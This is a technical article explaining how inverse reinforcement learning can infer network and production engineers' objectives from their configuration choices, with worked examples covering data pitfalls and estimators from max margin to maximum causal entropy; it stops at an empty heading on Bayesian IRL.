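# Inferring engineers' objectives from their configuration choices with inverse reinforcement learning

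## Configuration choices as evidence of what engineers want

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a decision maker's goal from their decisions. IRL assumes that the decisions were the best available, or close to it, and searches for a goal that would make them so. Here, the decision makers are engineers who run mobile networks, databases and factories, and their decisions are the values they choose for those systems' settings. Engineers weigh speed against reliability, or cost against spare capacity, whenever they change a setting, but they seldom record the rate at which they trade one for the other. If their choices are good, those choices should carry information about that rate.

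### What configuring a system involves

A configuration is the set of values an engineer gives to a system's adjustable parameters. A mobile network has thousands of these parameters, according to *Auric* (Mahimkar, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2021), which describes a configuration tool built at the American operator AT&T. A base station serves phones through several carriers, which are radio channels at particular frequencies, and each carrier has its own settings. One parameter caps the transmit power, between 0 and 60 dBm in steps of 0.6. Another determines how long a phone can sit idle before the network treats it as inactive, on a scale from 1 to 65,535. A third, a capacity threshold between 0 and 100, controls how the network spreads traffic across carriers, and engineers tune it differently from place to place.

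Experienced engineers, sometimes with help from the equipment vendor, usually start by writing a rule-book of default values for each type of carrier. If a parameter has a wide range, the engineers responsible for an area then change the default, watch how the service responds, and keep the change or roll it back. They watch performance indicators, the measurements people use to judge the system, such as throughput (the data delivered per second) or the share of calls that drop. The automation that Mahimkar and colleagues found in use could assign a default and check that a value was within its range, but it could not pick a good value from that range.

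Five years later, manual tuning was still the dominant approach, according to Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Automated RAN Configuration Tuning in Cellular Networks with Causal Learning*. They studied an operating network of more than a million cells (a cell is the area that one set of radio equipment covers), with 275 distinct parameters per cell. They say that manual tuning strongly favours safe settings because operators tolerate little risk on a live network. Large parts of the range of possible settings therefore go untried.

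The same setting can also work well in one place and poorly in another. In *BLINC*, Prasad, Polese and Melodia (2026) ran identical base-station settings on a private 5G network for users with fixed equipment and users in moving vehicles. The fixed users had steady throughput, while the moving users had worse and more variable service. Tuning the settings for the moving users raised their throughput to more than five times what it was under the default configuration. Inferring an engineer's goals from a setting therefore requires knowing what that setting does where it is used.

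### Why the goals go unwritten

One might expect the engineers simply to say what they are after. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, worked with planners at the chemical company Dow, who decide how many batches of each product a plant should make before it switches to the next. They give five reasons why the right goal for such a problem is often not explicitly known:

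- Some costs, such as the effect of wear and tear on a plant's reliability, are hard to put a number on.
- Uncertainty about future demand shapes the plan without appearing in the planning model.
- Nobody has settled how cost, throughput, flexibility and customer satisfaction rank against one another.
- A decision at one plant has effects elsewhere in the supply chain.
- Sometimes the documentation does not exist.

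Listing what the planners might care about was fairly easy, and an interview with one planner was enough. Working out how much each item mattered was difficult. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Problem from Solutions*, describe the same problem in networking, using the example of a phone user who chooses a nearby server to run a computing task. Delay and price both matter to this user, but their relative importance is unknown, and it differs between someone with an urgent task and someone who cares most that a secure computation succeeds.

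One reason to want the missing numbers is automation. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximize a score, which somebody has to supply, and Liu and colleagues warn that software trained on a biased score may drift away from the real aim. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) identifies Google Maps as the largest published real-world application of IRL. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

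Another reason to infer objectives is to explain decisions. Judging by the inferred numbers, planners at Dow based their decisions mainly on avoiding inventory shortages and keeping production cycles at a consistent length. Expert planners later confirmed in interviews that this made practical sense. Having the right objective also helps a model gain acceptance. Dixit and colleagues observe that when a planning model with the wrong goal produces unreasonable plans, its users stop trusting the whole model, including the parts that were right. An AI system that tunes a network would face the same problem with the engineers who have to approve its changes.

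### One radio cell as a decision problem

IRL needs a precise description of the situation in which the engineer chooses, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. We can introduce its parts with the example of an engineer who reviews a single radio cell once a week.

The **state** is what the engineer knows about the situation at the review: how busy the cell and its neighbors are, and perhaps which settings are already in place. The **action** is the choice the engineer makes in that state, such as setting load balancing to low, medium or high. **Transition probabilities** are the chances of each state next week, given this week's state and action. For instance, if the cell is congested now and the engineer chooses high, there might be a 70 percent chance that the congestion will be gone by the next review. The process is Markov because these chances depend only on the current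 state and action.

A **reward function** scores each action in each state. Analysts often build it as a weighted sum of **features**, which are quantities that may matter to the engineer, such as throughput. Each feature's **weight** sets how much it counts. A **policy** gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an engineer who always chooses medium when the cell is busy has a policy that puts probability 1 on medium in that state.

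The last part is the **discount factor**, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next week counts relative to this week. If the weekly rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the engineer's objective is to make the expected value of this total as large as possible. The discount factor can change which action is best. Say that an aggressive setting earns a reward of 12 this week but crowds a neighboring cell, so that next week brings only 6, while a cautious setting earns 10 in both weeks. Over those two weeks the aggressive setting is worth 12 + 6γ and the cautious one 10 + 10γ. The cautious setting is better whenever γ is above 1/2.

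Reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for the policy with the highest total reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from an expert's actions. The expert is the engineer, planner or operator being observed. The analyst has a record of states and the actions the expert took in them, knows or estimates the transition probabilities, and usually assumes a value for the discount factor γ. The analyst then looks for a reward function under which the expert's actions are optimal or nearly so.

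### Inferring the objective and copying the choices

A simpler approach is to copy the choices in the same record. Imitation learning does this by fitting a rule that predicts the expert's action from the state, much as one would train a program to label photographs. Rawat and Rust point out that this requires no assumption that the actions were optimal. It also requires no transition probabilities.

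The AT&T tool almost purely copies engineers' past choices. It finds existing carriers that resemble a new one in location and type, and recommends the values engineers gave them. Mahimkar and colleagues tested it on more than 400,000 carriers and report 96 percent accuracy, measured as agreement with the existing configuration. Copying may be all an operator needs to configure a new carrier in a familiar kind of location, but a tool can reproduce engineers' choices without representing any of their reasons.

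The reasons behind a choice start to matter when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied so little that past behavior offered almost no direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behavior under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. Ng and Russell made a similar case for machines. In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), they call the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", whereas a policy is a solution for one environment. This advantage depends on having found the right reward function, and several different ones may fit the same record of behavior.

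### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers were the first to work on inferring objectives from design choices. In the early 1960s, designers of automatic controls could compute the best controller for any performance index they wrote down, but they did not know which index to write down. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, describes designers who tried one index after another until the resulting controller looked good, so the real criterion was the designer's own judgment. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman had studied the reverse problem for linear systems, which is to find the index that a given controller optimizes. Obermayer and Muckler applied that problem to people, using existing mathematical models of human operators in tasks such as tracking a target. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent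 with an operator who optimizes. They also noted that the problem is trivial unless the index is restricted, because any controller, even an unstable one, is optimal for some index.

Economists came to the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Replacing it too early wasted money, and waiting too long risked a breakdown with passengers aboard. Part of the cost of a breakdown was lost customer goodwill, which did not appear in the accounts, so Rust set out to infer it, along with the other running costs, from ten years of monthly records. For example, replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the newer buses and $7,500 on a group of older ones, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust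 reasoned that if Zurcher was choosing well, running costs must have risen faster on the newer buses. Rust called this solving the "inverse" problem, and the line of work that followed is known as dynamic discrete choice.

The name IRL comes from computer science, where Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for it and defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems are optimizing. At Dow, Dixit and colleagues used inverse optimization, a closely related method from operations research in which the analyst knows the constraints on a decision and infers the objective from the solutions somebody chose.

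### A load-balancing setting with three values

A small invented example contains most of the difficulties. An engineer sets load balancing on one cell to low, medium or high. A higher setting moves phones to less busy carriers more readily, which raises throughput, but each move carries some risk of dropping a call. The engineer makes the choice once and it has no effect on later weeks, so there is no discounting to worry about and the objective is a single score:

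score = throughput − w × dropped calls

Throughput is in Mbit/s and dropped calls are in tenths of a percent. The weight w is therefore how much throughput, in Mbit/s, the engineer would give up to avoid one more tenth of a percent of dropped calls. The table gives each setting's results and its score for three possible values of w.

| Setting | Throughput | Dropped calls | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
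|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2 | 9.6 | 8 | **6** |
| Medium | 14 | 5 | 13 | **9** | 4 |
| High | 16 | 11 | **13.8** | 5 | −6 |

An engineer who hardly minds dropped calls should choose high, and one who minds them a great deal should choose low. Suppose that the record shows medium. If medium was the best choice, it scored at least as well as low:

14 − 5w ≥ 10 − 2w, so w ≤ 4/3

It also scored at least as well as high:

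14 − 5w ≥ 16 − 11w, so w ≥ 1/3

The choice of medium therefore implies only that w lies between 1/3 and 4/3. Going from low to medium gains 4 Mbit/s for 3 extra tenths of a percent of dropped calls, a rate of 4/3, and the engineer accepted that trade. Going from medium to high gains only 2 Mbit/s for 6 extra tenths, a rate of 1/3, and the engineer turned it down. Had the engineer chosen low or high, the choice would have set only one limit on w.

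Even an interval this wide can be useful. If a software upgrade cut dropped calls at the high setting from 11 tenths of a percent to 6 tenths and changed nothing else, high would score 16 − 6w. That beats both alternatives for every w between 1/3 and 4/3, so the engineer should switch to high. A program that had copied the old choice would stay on medium. If the upgrade cut dropped calls only to 8 tenths, high would beat medium for w below 2/3 and lose to it for w above 2/3, so the interval would not determine which setting is better.

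All of this assumes that the engineer's choice and the engineer's score are related as the example says. Medium may not have been the best of the three by the engineer's own standards. An engineer who tried medium, got no complaints and moved on to the next cell has revealed much less about w than one who compared all three. Even if medium was the best, the choice doesn't identify a single w, because every value from 1/3 to 4/3 explains it equally well. The score itself may also not match what the engineer cares about. It includes throughput and dropped calls because the example put them there, but something else may have determined the choice, such as the rule-book default or the prospect of having to explain an outage.

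## From configuration records to a decision problem

The load-balancing example specified the options, their effects and the engineer's two concerns. An operator's records don't specify these directly, so the analyst has to decide which entries count as choices, what else the engineer could have chosen, and what the engineer thought each option would do. A mistake in any of these decisions can lead the analyst to infer the wrong objective.

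### What operators record

*CIPAT* (Patel, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes 490 days of records from a national American operator, covering more than 1.5 million 4G cells. For each cell and day, the records include the values of 318 configuration parameters, along with attributes such as the hardware, the frequency band and whether the area is urban or rural. They also include performance indicators and 56 intermediate measurements, such as signal strength and the number of connected phones, which the operator takes every 15 minutes and combines into daily figures.

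These records are daily snapshots of the values in force. Patel and colleagues found changes by comparing consecutive days, so they would miss a value that an engineer tried and withdrew between two snapshots. A change log would include it. A ticket, or work order, might also give the reason for a change, or show that an engineer examined a cell and decided not to change it. Patel and colleagues list no tickets among their data.

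Several people can influence a value in a snapshot. At AT&T, according to Mahimkar and colleagues, outside contractors install a new carrier and load its first settings, sometimes making mistakes or using an outdated rule-book. Engineers then put the carrier into service and tune it by trial and error, which used to take them hours or days. The rule-book also changes as new features and technologies arrive. Patel and colleagues add that only a small fraction of the changes engineers try are widely adopted.

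The same value in a snapshot could therefore be a default set by the rule book's author, a contractor's mistake, part of an unfinished trial or a local engineer's deliberate choice. IRL treats them all as the local engineer's deliberate choices unless the analyst separates them first.

### States, actions, constraints and features

The table shows what the parts of a decision problem might be for a radio cell, and what they are in the production planning that Dixit and colleagues studied at Dow.

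| Part | Tuning a radio cell | Planning production at Dow |
|---|---|---|
| State | Type of area, hardware, traffic, settings now in force | Inventory, customer orders, forecast demand |
| Action | New values for some parameters, or no change | Number of batches of each product in each production cycle |
| Constraints | Permitted ranges, software version, settings that must change together | One product at a time, in a fixed order, within inventory limits |
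| Candidate features | Throughput, dropped calls, coverage, cost of making a change | Inventory cost, shortages, surpluses, irregular cycles, idle time |

Defining the actions requires deciding which parameters engineers really choose. Mahimkar and colleagues started with more than 3,000 parameters per carrier and found 65 that take values from a range. The engineers confirmed that they often tune these 65, but 26 of them apply to a pair of neighboring carriers, so not all are separate choices. Engineers also change some parameters together. In *Chroma*, a study of configuration changes at a large mobile operator, Ge, Ge and colleagues (2023) found that engineers who narrow a cell's uplink channel always widen its downlink channel. They treated two parameters as one action if more than 90 percent of the changes to one coincided with changes to the other, and if the two sets of changes overlapped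 enough overall.

The state should include whatever the engineers respond to, but the number of possible states grows quickly as quantities are added. Rawat and Rust note that dividing each of d quantities into N levels gives Nᵈ states, so ten quantities at ten levels each make ten billion. Leaving out a relevant quantity also causes problems. Ge and colleagues show that strengthening the reference signal raised throughput at a rural site, lowered it at a suburban one and made no difference at an urban one. If the state omitted the type of area, engineers who strengthened the signal only at rural sites would look inconsistent.

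For features, an analyst might start with the operator's own score. The engineers in the study by Ge and colleagues monitor and tune the network with a composite quality index built from seven indicators, including throughput, dropped sessions and time without service. It has the form

index = Σ Wᵢ exp(EᵢKᵢ)

where Kᵢ is an indicator and Wᵢ and Eᵢ are constants, whose values the operator keeps secret. This is a written objective of a sort, but an incomplete one. Ge and colleagues had to consider traffic volume alongside it, because the index leaves volume out. When they tried out their recommended changes, engineers also kept some that had brought no improvement, on the grounds that these prepared the network for future conditions. No feature built from current indicators would capture that motive. Dixit and colleagues left some business-specific features out of their list for confidentiality.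 IRL can't give a weight to a feature that isn't on the list, and it may credit that feature's influence to another one that tends to move with it.

### One choice or a sequence of choices

A single-choice model is enough when today's setting does not affect the engineer's later situation or options. The demonstration by Liu and colleagues is in effect such a problem. Their software picks one of seven ways to reword a request to an image generator, and they set the discount factor γ to 0, so nothing after the present choice counts.

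Dixit and colleagues also treat each production plan as one choice, although it covers 200 time periods, because the planner draws up the whole plan at once. This is an imperfect fit because planners regularly revise the plan and carry out only its first few periods. One planner confirmed that they take less care over the later periods. The 70 plans therefore mostly record what planners intended to do, and some of those intentions were tentative.

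A sequential model is necessary when changing a setting carries a penalty. In the load-balancing example, suppose the engineer's true weight on dropped calls is w = 1. The cell is on low, which scores 8 a week, and medium would score 9. Switching takes the cell off the air, which lowers the score by 3 once. If conditions stay the same, the gain of 1 a week is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the engineer should switch whenever γ is above 2/3. An analyst who counts only the first week would compare medium's 14 − 5w − 3 with low's 10 − 2w. If the engineer switched, this analyst would wrongly conclude that w is at most 1/3.

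Trials are another reason to model the sequence of choices. An engineer may set a cell to high for a week to see what happens, without expecting high to be the best setting, because the results will improve later choices. A single-choice model would treat every such trial as a preference for the value being tried. Rawat and Rust explain that to model someone who learns this way, the state has to include that person's current beliefs about what each option will bring.

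### Unchanged defaults and shared systems

Over the 490 days that Patel and colleagues covered, 129 of the 318 parameters didn't change on any 4G cell. The engineers may have considered those values and approved of them, or they may never have looked at them. If the analyst counts every cell on every day as a decision, the data will contain hundreds of millions of decisions to do nothing, which will far outnumber the decisions somebody actually made. The inferred objective will then favor the rule-book's values.

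The analyst can limit this by keeping only the parameters that engineers say they tune, or only the occasions with evidence of a review, such as a ticket or a change to a related setting. The analyst can also model attention directly, with some probability that nobody looked at the cell that week. That probability is hard to estimate from snapshots alone, because an engineer who looked and was satisfied leaves the same record as one who never looked. A value that someone did change can also result from neglect, since some settings in AT&T's network were left over from old trials.

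Several people also share each system. Mahimkar and colleagues divide the network into 28 markets, each typically run by its own group of engineers, and at Dow several planners schedule the same plant. Dixit and colleagues assume that the planners all have the same objective and treat their plans as one person's work. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred objective may not match any planner's. In the load-balancing example, an engineer with w = 0.2 chooses high and a colleague with w = 2 chooses low. No single w makes both choices optimal, and a compromise such as w = 1 predicts medium, which neither chose. Fitting each group of engineers separately avoids the problem but leaves less data for each group.

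### What engineers knew and the log omits

Engineers at AT&T rejected some of the configuration tool's suggestions because of local terrain or signal propagation, which the tool's data did not cover. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how such a gap can mislead IRL. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose badly a quarter of the time, even though every choice was right. An engineer who uses a lower power setting on the quarter of sites that face a hill would look just as error-prone if the data left out terrain.

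Economists model hidden information by splitting the state into a part that everyone sees and a part that only the decision maker sees. The decision maker always takes the best action given both parts, but the choices look random to an analyst who sees only one, so the model assigns them probabilities. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, the hidden part is drawn anew each period, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded state. This fits a passing circumstance, such as a complaint that came in that morning, but it fits terrain poorly because a hill affects the engineer's choices in the same way every week.

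Benac and colleagues instead estimate how much information might be missing. They fit one reward function to all the data, then adjust the reward separately for each episode (one patient's treatment, or one cell's history). They look for the smallest total adjustment that makes the recorded actions close to optimal. A large total suggests that the experts were responding to something missing from the data, though it doesn't show what. This inference assumes that the experts chose well, since careless choices would also need large adjustments. Benac and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive-care records, but not on configuration data.

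### Finding out what a setting does

To say that an engineer preferred medium to high, the analyst needs to know what each setting would have done. Patel and colleagues show a cell whose throughput changed markedly when a snowstorm hit, although nobody had changed its configuration. Their data include no information about weather, network disruptions or large public events. A neural network they trained to predict throughput from a cell's configuration and attributes left about 43 percent of the variation unexplained. That fell to about 13 percent when they replaced the configuration with intermediate measurements such as signal strength and traffic, because these already reflect the weather and the crowds.

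The effects of one change can also be hard to separate from those of another. Ge and colleagues found that nearly 90 percent of configuration changes came within a week of another change on the same cell, so they excluded cases where unrelated changes coincided. For the rest, they compared the week before the change with the week after, both at sites that changed and at sites that didn't. This comparison removes the effects of influences that both groups share, such as a regional holiday, but not of other influences that affected only the changed sites.

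Many values have no results to compare because engineers tune cautiously, as Xue and colleagues describe. Ge and colleagues add that engineers choose trial sites selectively, favoring places with heavy traffic or fast-moving users. In the load-balancing example, the lower limit on w came entirely from the results of the high setting. If nobody had run a similar cell on high, the choice of medium would show only that w is at most 4/3.

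### What the engineer expected the setting to do

Even a perfect estimate of a setting's effect may be the wrong input for IRL, because engineers choose according to the effects they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. If an engineer avoids the high setting because they expect it to drop more calls than it would, an analyst who puts the true figure into the model will overestimate how much the engineer minds dropped calls. Patel and colleagues learned from operators that changes often fail to meet expectations, so gaps between expected and actual effects are probably common.

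Patel and colleagues also report that engineers tune by the direction of an effect. For example, they expect raising the transmit power to raise the average signal strength whatever the weather. The data broadly support this expectation. In a market with a strong tourist season, the estimated direction of that effect was the same in peak and low season for 90 percent of the combinations of cell attributes. But directions alone don't determine the weight w. If a higher load-balancing setting raises both throughput and dropped calls, inferring w also requires knowing how large an increase in each the engineer expected.

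Rawat and Rust treat beliefs as something to infer alongside the reward function and the discount factor. A common shortcut is to assume that the engineer's beliefs match the measured probabilities. This assumption is easier to defend when engineers have made the same change many times and seen the results than when they are trying something new. For less familiar changes, the analyst can try to reconstruct the information the engineer had at the time, such as earlier trials nearby, the vendor's advice or a prediction written in a ticket.

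At Dow, the model includes the demand forecast the planners used, but they may have expected demand to differ from it. When Dixit and colleagues let the weights differ between products, they warned that a heavy weight on avoiding shortages might come from a forecast that was consistently too low. A planner who knows that a product's forecast runs low will hold extra stock, even if shortages of that product matter no more to them than shortages of others.

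### When a missing constraint looks like a preference

IRL explains why an engineer rejected an option by the results it would have produced, and this explanation is false if the option was never available. Suppose the software on our radio cell doesn't support the high setting, and the engineer doesn't mind dropped calls, so w = 0. The engineer chooses medium because it has the highest throughput of the two available settings. An analyst who thinks high was available will apply the earlier reasoning and conclude that w is at least 1/3, mistaking the software's limit for a dislike of dropped calls. Ge and colleagues describe limits of this sort, where a value works only with a certain software release or after someone has activated a feature.

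Something similar may have happened at Dow. The inferred weight on avoiding idle time was moderate, which suggested that planners balance it against keeping inventory in the desired range. The planner whom Dixit and colleagues interviewed disagreed, and said that idling the plant was rarely even a consideration. But the plans contained a few short gaps in production, which would have been hard to reconcile with a heavy penalty on idle time. Dixit and colleagues don't know what caused the gaps. If an outside event forced the plant to stop, the inference wrongly counted the stop as the planners' choice.

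The opposite mistake, ruling out high when it was available, loses information because the choice of medium no longer sets a lower limit on w. Many restrictions on live networks fall between a constraint and a preference. For example, some parameter changes require taking a carrier off the air. Mahimkar and colleagues avoided making these changes on carriers already in service and planned to make them later, in quiet maintenance periods. Since the changes were possible but disruptive, the model should represent this kind of restriction as a penalty with its own weight.

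### Whose choices networking studies have used

The difficulties so far concern records of real engineers at work, and most IRL research on networks avoids them by using other experts. Liu and colleagues survey nine studies, on problems such as allocating transmit power, predicting the quality of routes and steering drones. They do not describe the expert in any of these studies as an engineer configuring a network. One study infers the aims of radars that may be tracking a target together, another infers the aims of attackers on connected devices, and a third concerns the steps of a search algorithm. *Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also among the nine, notes that researchers on network load balancing had not yet widely adopted IRL.

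In their demonstration, Liu and colleagues wanted to learn what human users like in a generated picture, but they used the language model GPT-4 to simulate the users and score the images. The IRL method improved the scores by 0.33 on average, against 0.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a ready-made measure of image quality. Since GPT-4 also scored the images in this comparison, the result shows that the method learned GPT-4's preferences. *ARM-IRL* (2025), which uses IRL to build a measure of a system's resilience to threats, acknowledges that it had no input from real operators either. Heuristic algorithms supplied the expert behavior instead, including the choice of new routes for network traffic.

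A researcher who writes an artificial expert's objective can check whether IRL recovers it. But success in that test is weak evidence that IRL will work for engineers, who, unlike a program, may have unrecorded knowledge of the terrain or leave a default in place because they were busy with other work.

No published study appears to have fitted IRL to the configuration logs of real engineers, although records of real decisions can be used to infer objectives. Rust's bus-engine study used a real superintendent's records, and Dixit and colleagues cite inverse-optimization studies based on clinical treatment plans and investment portfolios. Their own work at Dow comes closest to the configuration problem, but it applies inverse optimization to production plans.

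## Estimating the objective when choices are assumed near-optimal

After settling the options, their expected effects and the features that might matter, the analyst still has to find the weights. In the load-balancing example, a single choice of medium showed only that w, the weight on dropped calls, lies between 1/3 and 4/3. An estimator turns such evidence into one value of w or a probability for each possible value. The estimators below all assume that the engineer chose the best option or something close to it. They differ in how they pick among values that fit equally well and in how they treat choices that no single value can explain.

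### Maximum margin and feature matching

The first IRL algorithms looked for the objective under which the expert's choice beats every alternative by the widest margin. In the example, medium beats low by 4 − 3w points and high by 6w − 2. Raising w shrinks the margin over low and widens the margin over high, so the smaller margin is largest where the two are equal, at w = 2/3, where both are 2 points. The record fits w = 1/2 and w = 1 equally well, so maximizing the margin is only a way to break the tie.

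In a sequential problem the alternatives are whole policies, and there are too many to list. The algorithm starts with a small set of policies and finds the weights that give the expert the widest margin over them. It then computes the best policy under these weights, adds it to the set and repeats. According to Rawat and Rust, a later version from 2006 requires a wider margin over policies that differ more from the expert's.

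This approach can fail when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose that an engineer reviews 100 similar cells and chooses low for 16 of them, medium for 79 and high for 5. Average throughput is then 13.46 Mbit/s and dropped calls average 4.82 tenths of a percent, for an average score of 13.46 − 4.82w. This score beats always choosing low only if w is at most 1.23, and beats always choosing medium only if w is at least 3, so no value of w satisfies both conditions. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real experts are often inconsistent in this way, because their choices are noisy and the analyst's features miss some of what they care about.

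Feature matching, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004, gets around the problem by asking for less. A policy's feature count is the discounted total of a feature that the policy can expect to produce,

feature count = expected value of f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where f₀, f₁ and so on are the feature's values in successive weeks. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature counts. A policy with the same feature counts as the expert therefore earns the same total as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Software can match the expert's performance this way without anyone knowing the weights.

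That is useful for automation but not for an analyst who wants the weights themselves. Feature matching can also fail to determine a unique policy. In the example, only the original split of 16, 79 and 5 averages 13.46 Mbit/s and 4.82 tenths of a percent. If the cell had a fourth setting, many splits could produce those averages, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one.

### The softmax model

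To learn from inconsistent choices, the analyst needs a behavior model, which is an assumed link from the engineer's objective to the engineer's choices. The most common one is the softmax model, in which better options are more likely but no option is impossible:

P(option) = exp(β × its score) / (sum of exp(β × score) over all options)

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices favor better options. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Economists call this formula the logit model and have used it for single choices since the 1970s.

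The table shows the calculation for w = 0.8 and β = 1. Subtracting 10 from every score keeps the numbers small and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| Setting | Score | exp(score − 10) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.4 | 0.20 | 16% |
| Medium | 10 | 1 | 79% |
| High | 7.2 | 0.06 | 5% |

To go backwards from choices to weights, the analyst looks for the β and w that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Under the softmax model, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities equals β times the difference between their scores. The 100 choices split 16, 79 and 5 therefore give two equations:

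β(4 − 3w) = ln(79/16) = 1.597

β(6w − 2) = ln(79/5) = 2.760

Doubling the first equation and adding the second eliminates w and leaves 6β = 5.954, so β is about 0.99. Substituting β into either equation gives w as about 0.80. These match the values used to generate the split, apart from small differences caused by rounding to whole choices.

With 100 choices, the standard error of w is about 0.06, which puts w between roughly 0.69 and 0.91. This range is much narrower than the interval from 1/3 to 4/3, and the extra precision comes entirely from the 21 choices other than medium. If the softmax model correctly describes why engineers pick inferior options, how often they pick one indicates how inferior they find it. If the engineer had chosen medium all 100 times, we would learn less about w, because any value between 1/3 and 4/3 would fit those choices and the fit would keep improving as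 β grew without limit.

### Maximum causal entropy for sequences of choices

When today's setting affects later weeks, the softmax model has to compare long-run values instead of single scores. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, counting what follows, and let V(s) be the value of being in state s before choosing. If r(s, a) is the reward and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, the two are linked by

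Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Together they make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q in place of the logarithm, and the soft version approaches it as β grows. The probability of each action is again a softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

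The earlier cell with w = 1 would score 9 a week on medium and 8 on low, and switching in either direction loses 3 points once. In this example, β is 1, γ is 0.9, and high is left out. If this is the last week, switching scores 9 − 3 = 6 and staying scores 8, so the engineer switches with a probability of 12 percent. With two weeks left, the probability of switching in the first week is 23 percent, because the better setting will still be in place in the second. If the reviews go on indefinitely, it is 53 percent. An analyst who knew that β was 1 but ignored the future would infer from that 53 percent rate a w of about 0.29 instead of 1.

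Ziebart and colleagues derived these equations from feature matching. Many policies may match the expert's feature counts, so they proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness. Choosing it avoids assuming any pattern in the expert's behavior beyond what the feature counts require. Its action probabilities are the softmax above, with the reward a weighted sum of the features. This method, called maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the choices. An earlier version from 2008 also counted randomness in the environment, which biased it toward risky actions.

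The method takes the recorded states and actions, the features, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and returns a weight for each feature. It starts from a guess at the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, which gives the probability of each action in each state.
2. Follow that policy forward from the starting states, by calculation or simulation, to get the model's feature counts.
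3. Change each weight in proportion to the expert's feature count minus the model's feature count.

The difference in the third step is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so moving the weights in that direction makes the recorded choices more probable. When the gradient reaches zero, the model's feature counts match the expert's. Maximizing entropy and maximizing likelihood therefore give the same weights.

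We can work through one step of this on the 100 load-balancing choices, folding β into the weights so that throughput has weight β and dropped calls have a penalty of βw. If both start at 1, the model predicts low, medium and high in 27, 72 and 1 percent of cases, with averages of 12.96 for throughput and 4.28 for dropped calls. The engineer's averages were both higher, at 13.46 and 4.82, so a step of size 0.1 raises the weight on throughput to 1.05 and lowers the penalty on dropped calls to 0.95. This makes w 0.90, and further steps bring it to 0.80.

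### Two explanations of the same formula

Economists derived the same equations without using entropy. In dynamic discrete choice, the engineer always picks the best option, and the choices look random only because the analyst can't see part of the state. The unseen part is added to each option's score as an extra term.

If the extra terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, these probabilities are exactly the softmax ones. The parameter β is the inverse of the distribution's scale, so larger terms mean a smaller β. If the terms average zero, the logarithmic expression in the soft Bellman equation, (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), is the expected total of the best option, which someone planning ahead would use as the value of next week's choice. The two fields therefore have the same choice probabilities and likelihood, and they estimate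 the same weights from the same data and features.

The two formulations still differ in how they explain the randomness. With w = 0.8 and β = 1, the soft value of the load-balancing choice is 10.23, which is 0.62 more than the engineer's average score of 9.61 from throughput and dropped calls. In the entropy formulation, this difference is a bonus the engineer gets from choosing at random, while in the economists' version it is the average benefit of the hidden factors behind the engineer's choices. For example, when the engineer picked high, which was rare, those factors must have been worth about 3 points in its favor on average.

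Software that maximized the inferred score would choose medium every time and score 10. This would improve on the engineer's 9.61 if the engineer's other choices were mistakes. But if those choices responded to real conditions that the log omits, the engineer was scoring 10.23 and the software would do worse. The choices alone fit both explanations equally well, so an operator can't tell from them whether the software would help.

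Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would value randomness for its own sake. They mention a different justification, from a 2015 model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which learning about the options before choosing takes effort. A person who uses that effort optimally also chooses with softmax probabilities, at least for a single choice. This explanation would suit an engineer who has a few minutes per cell and stops investigating once one setting looks good enough.

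### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

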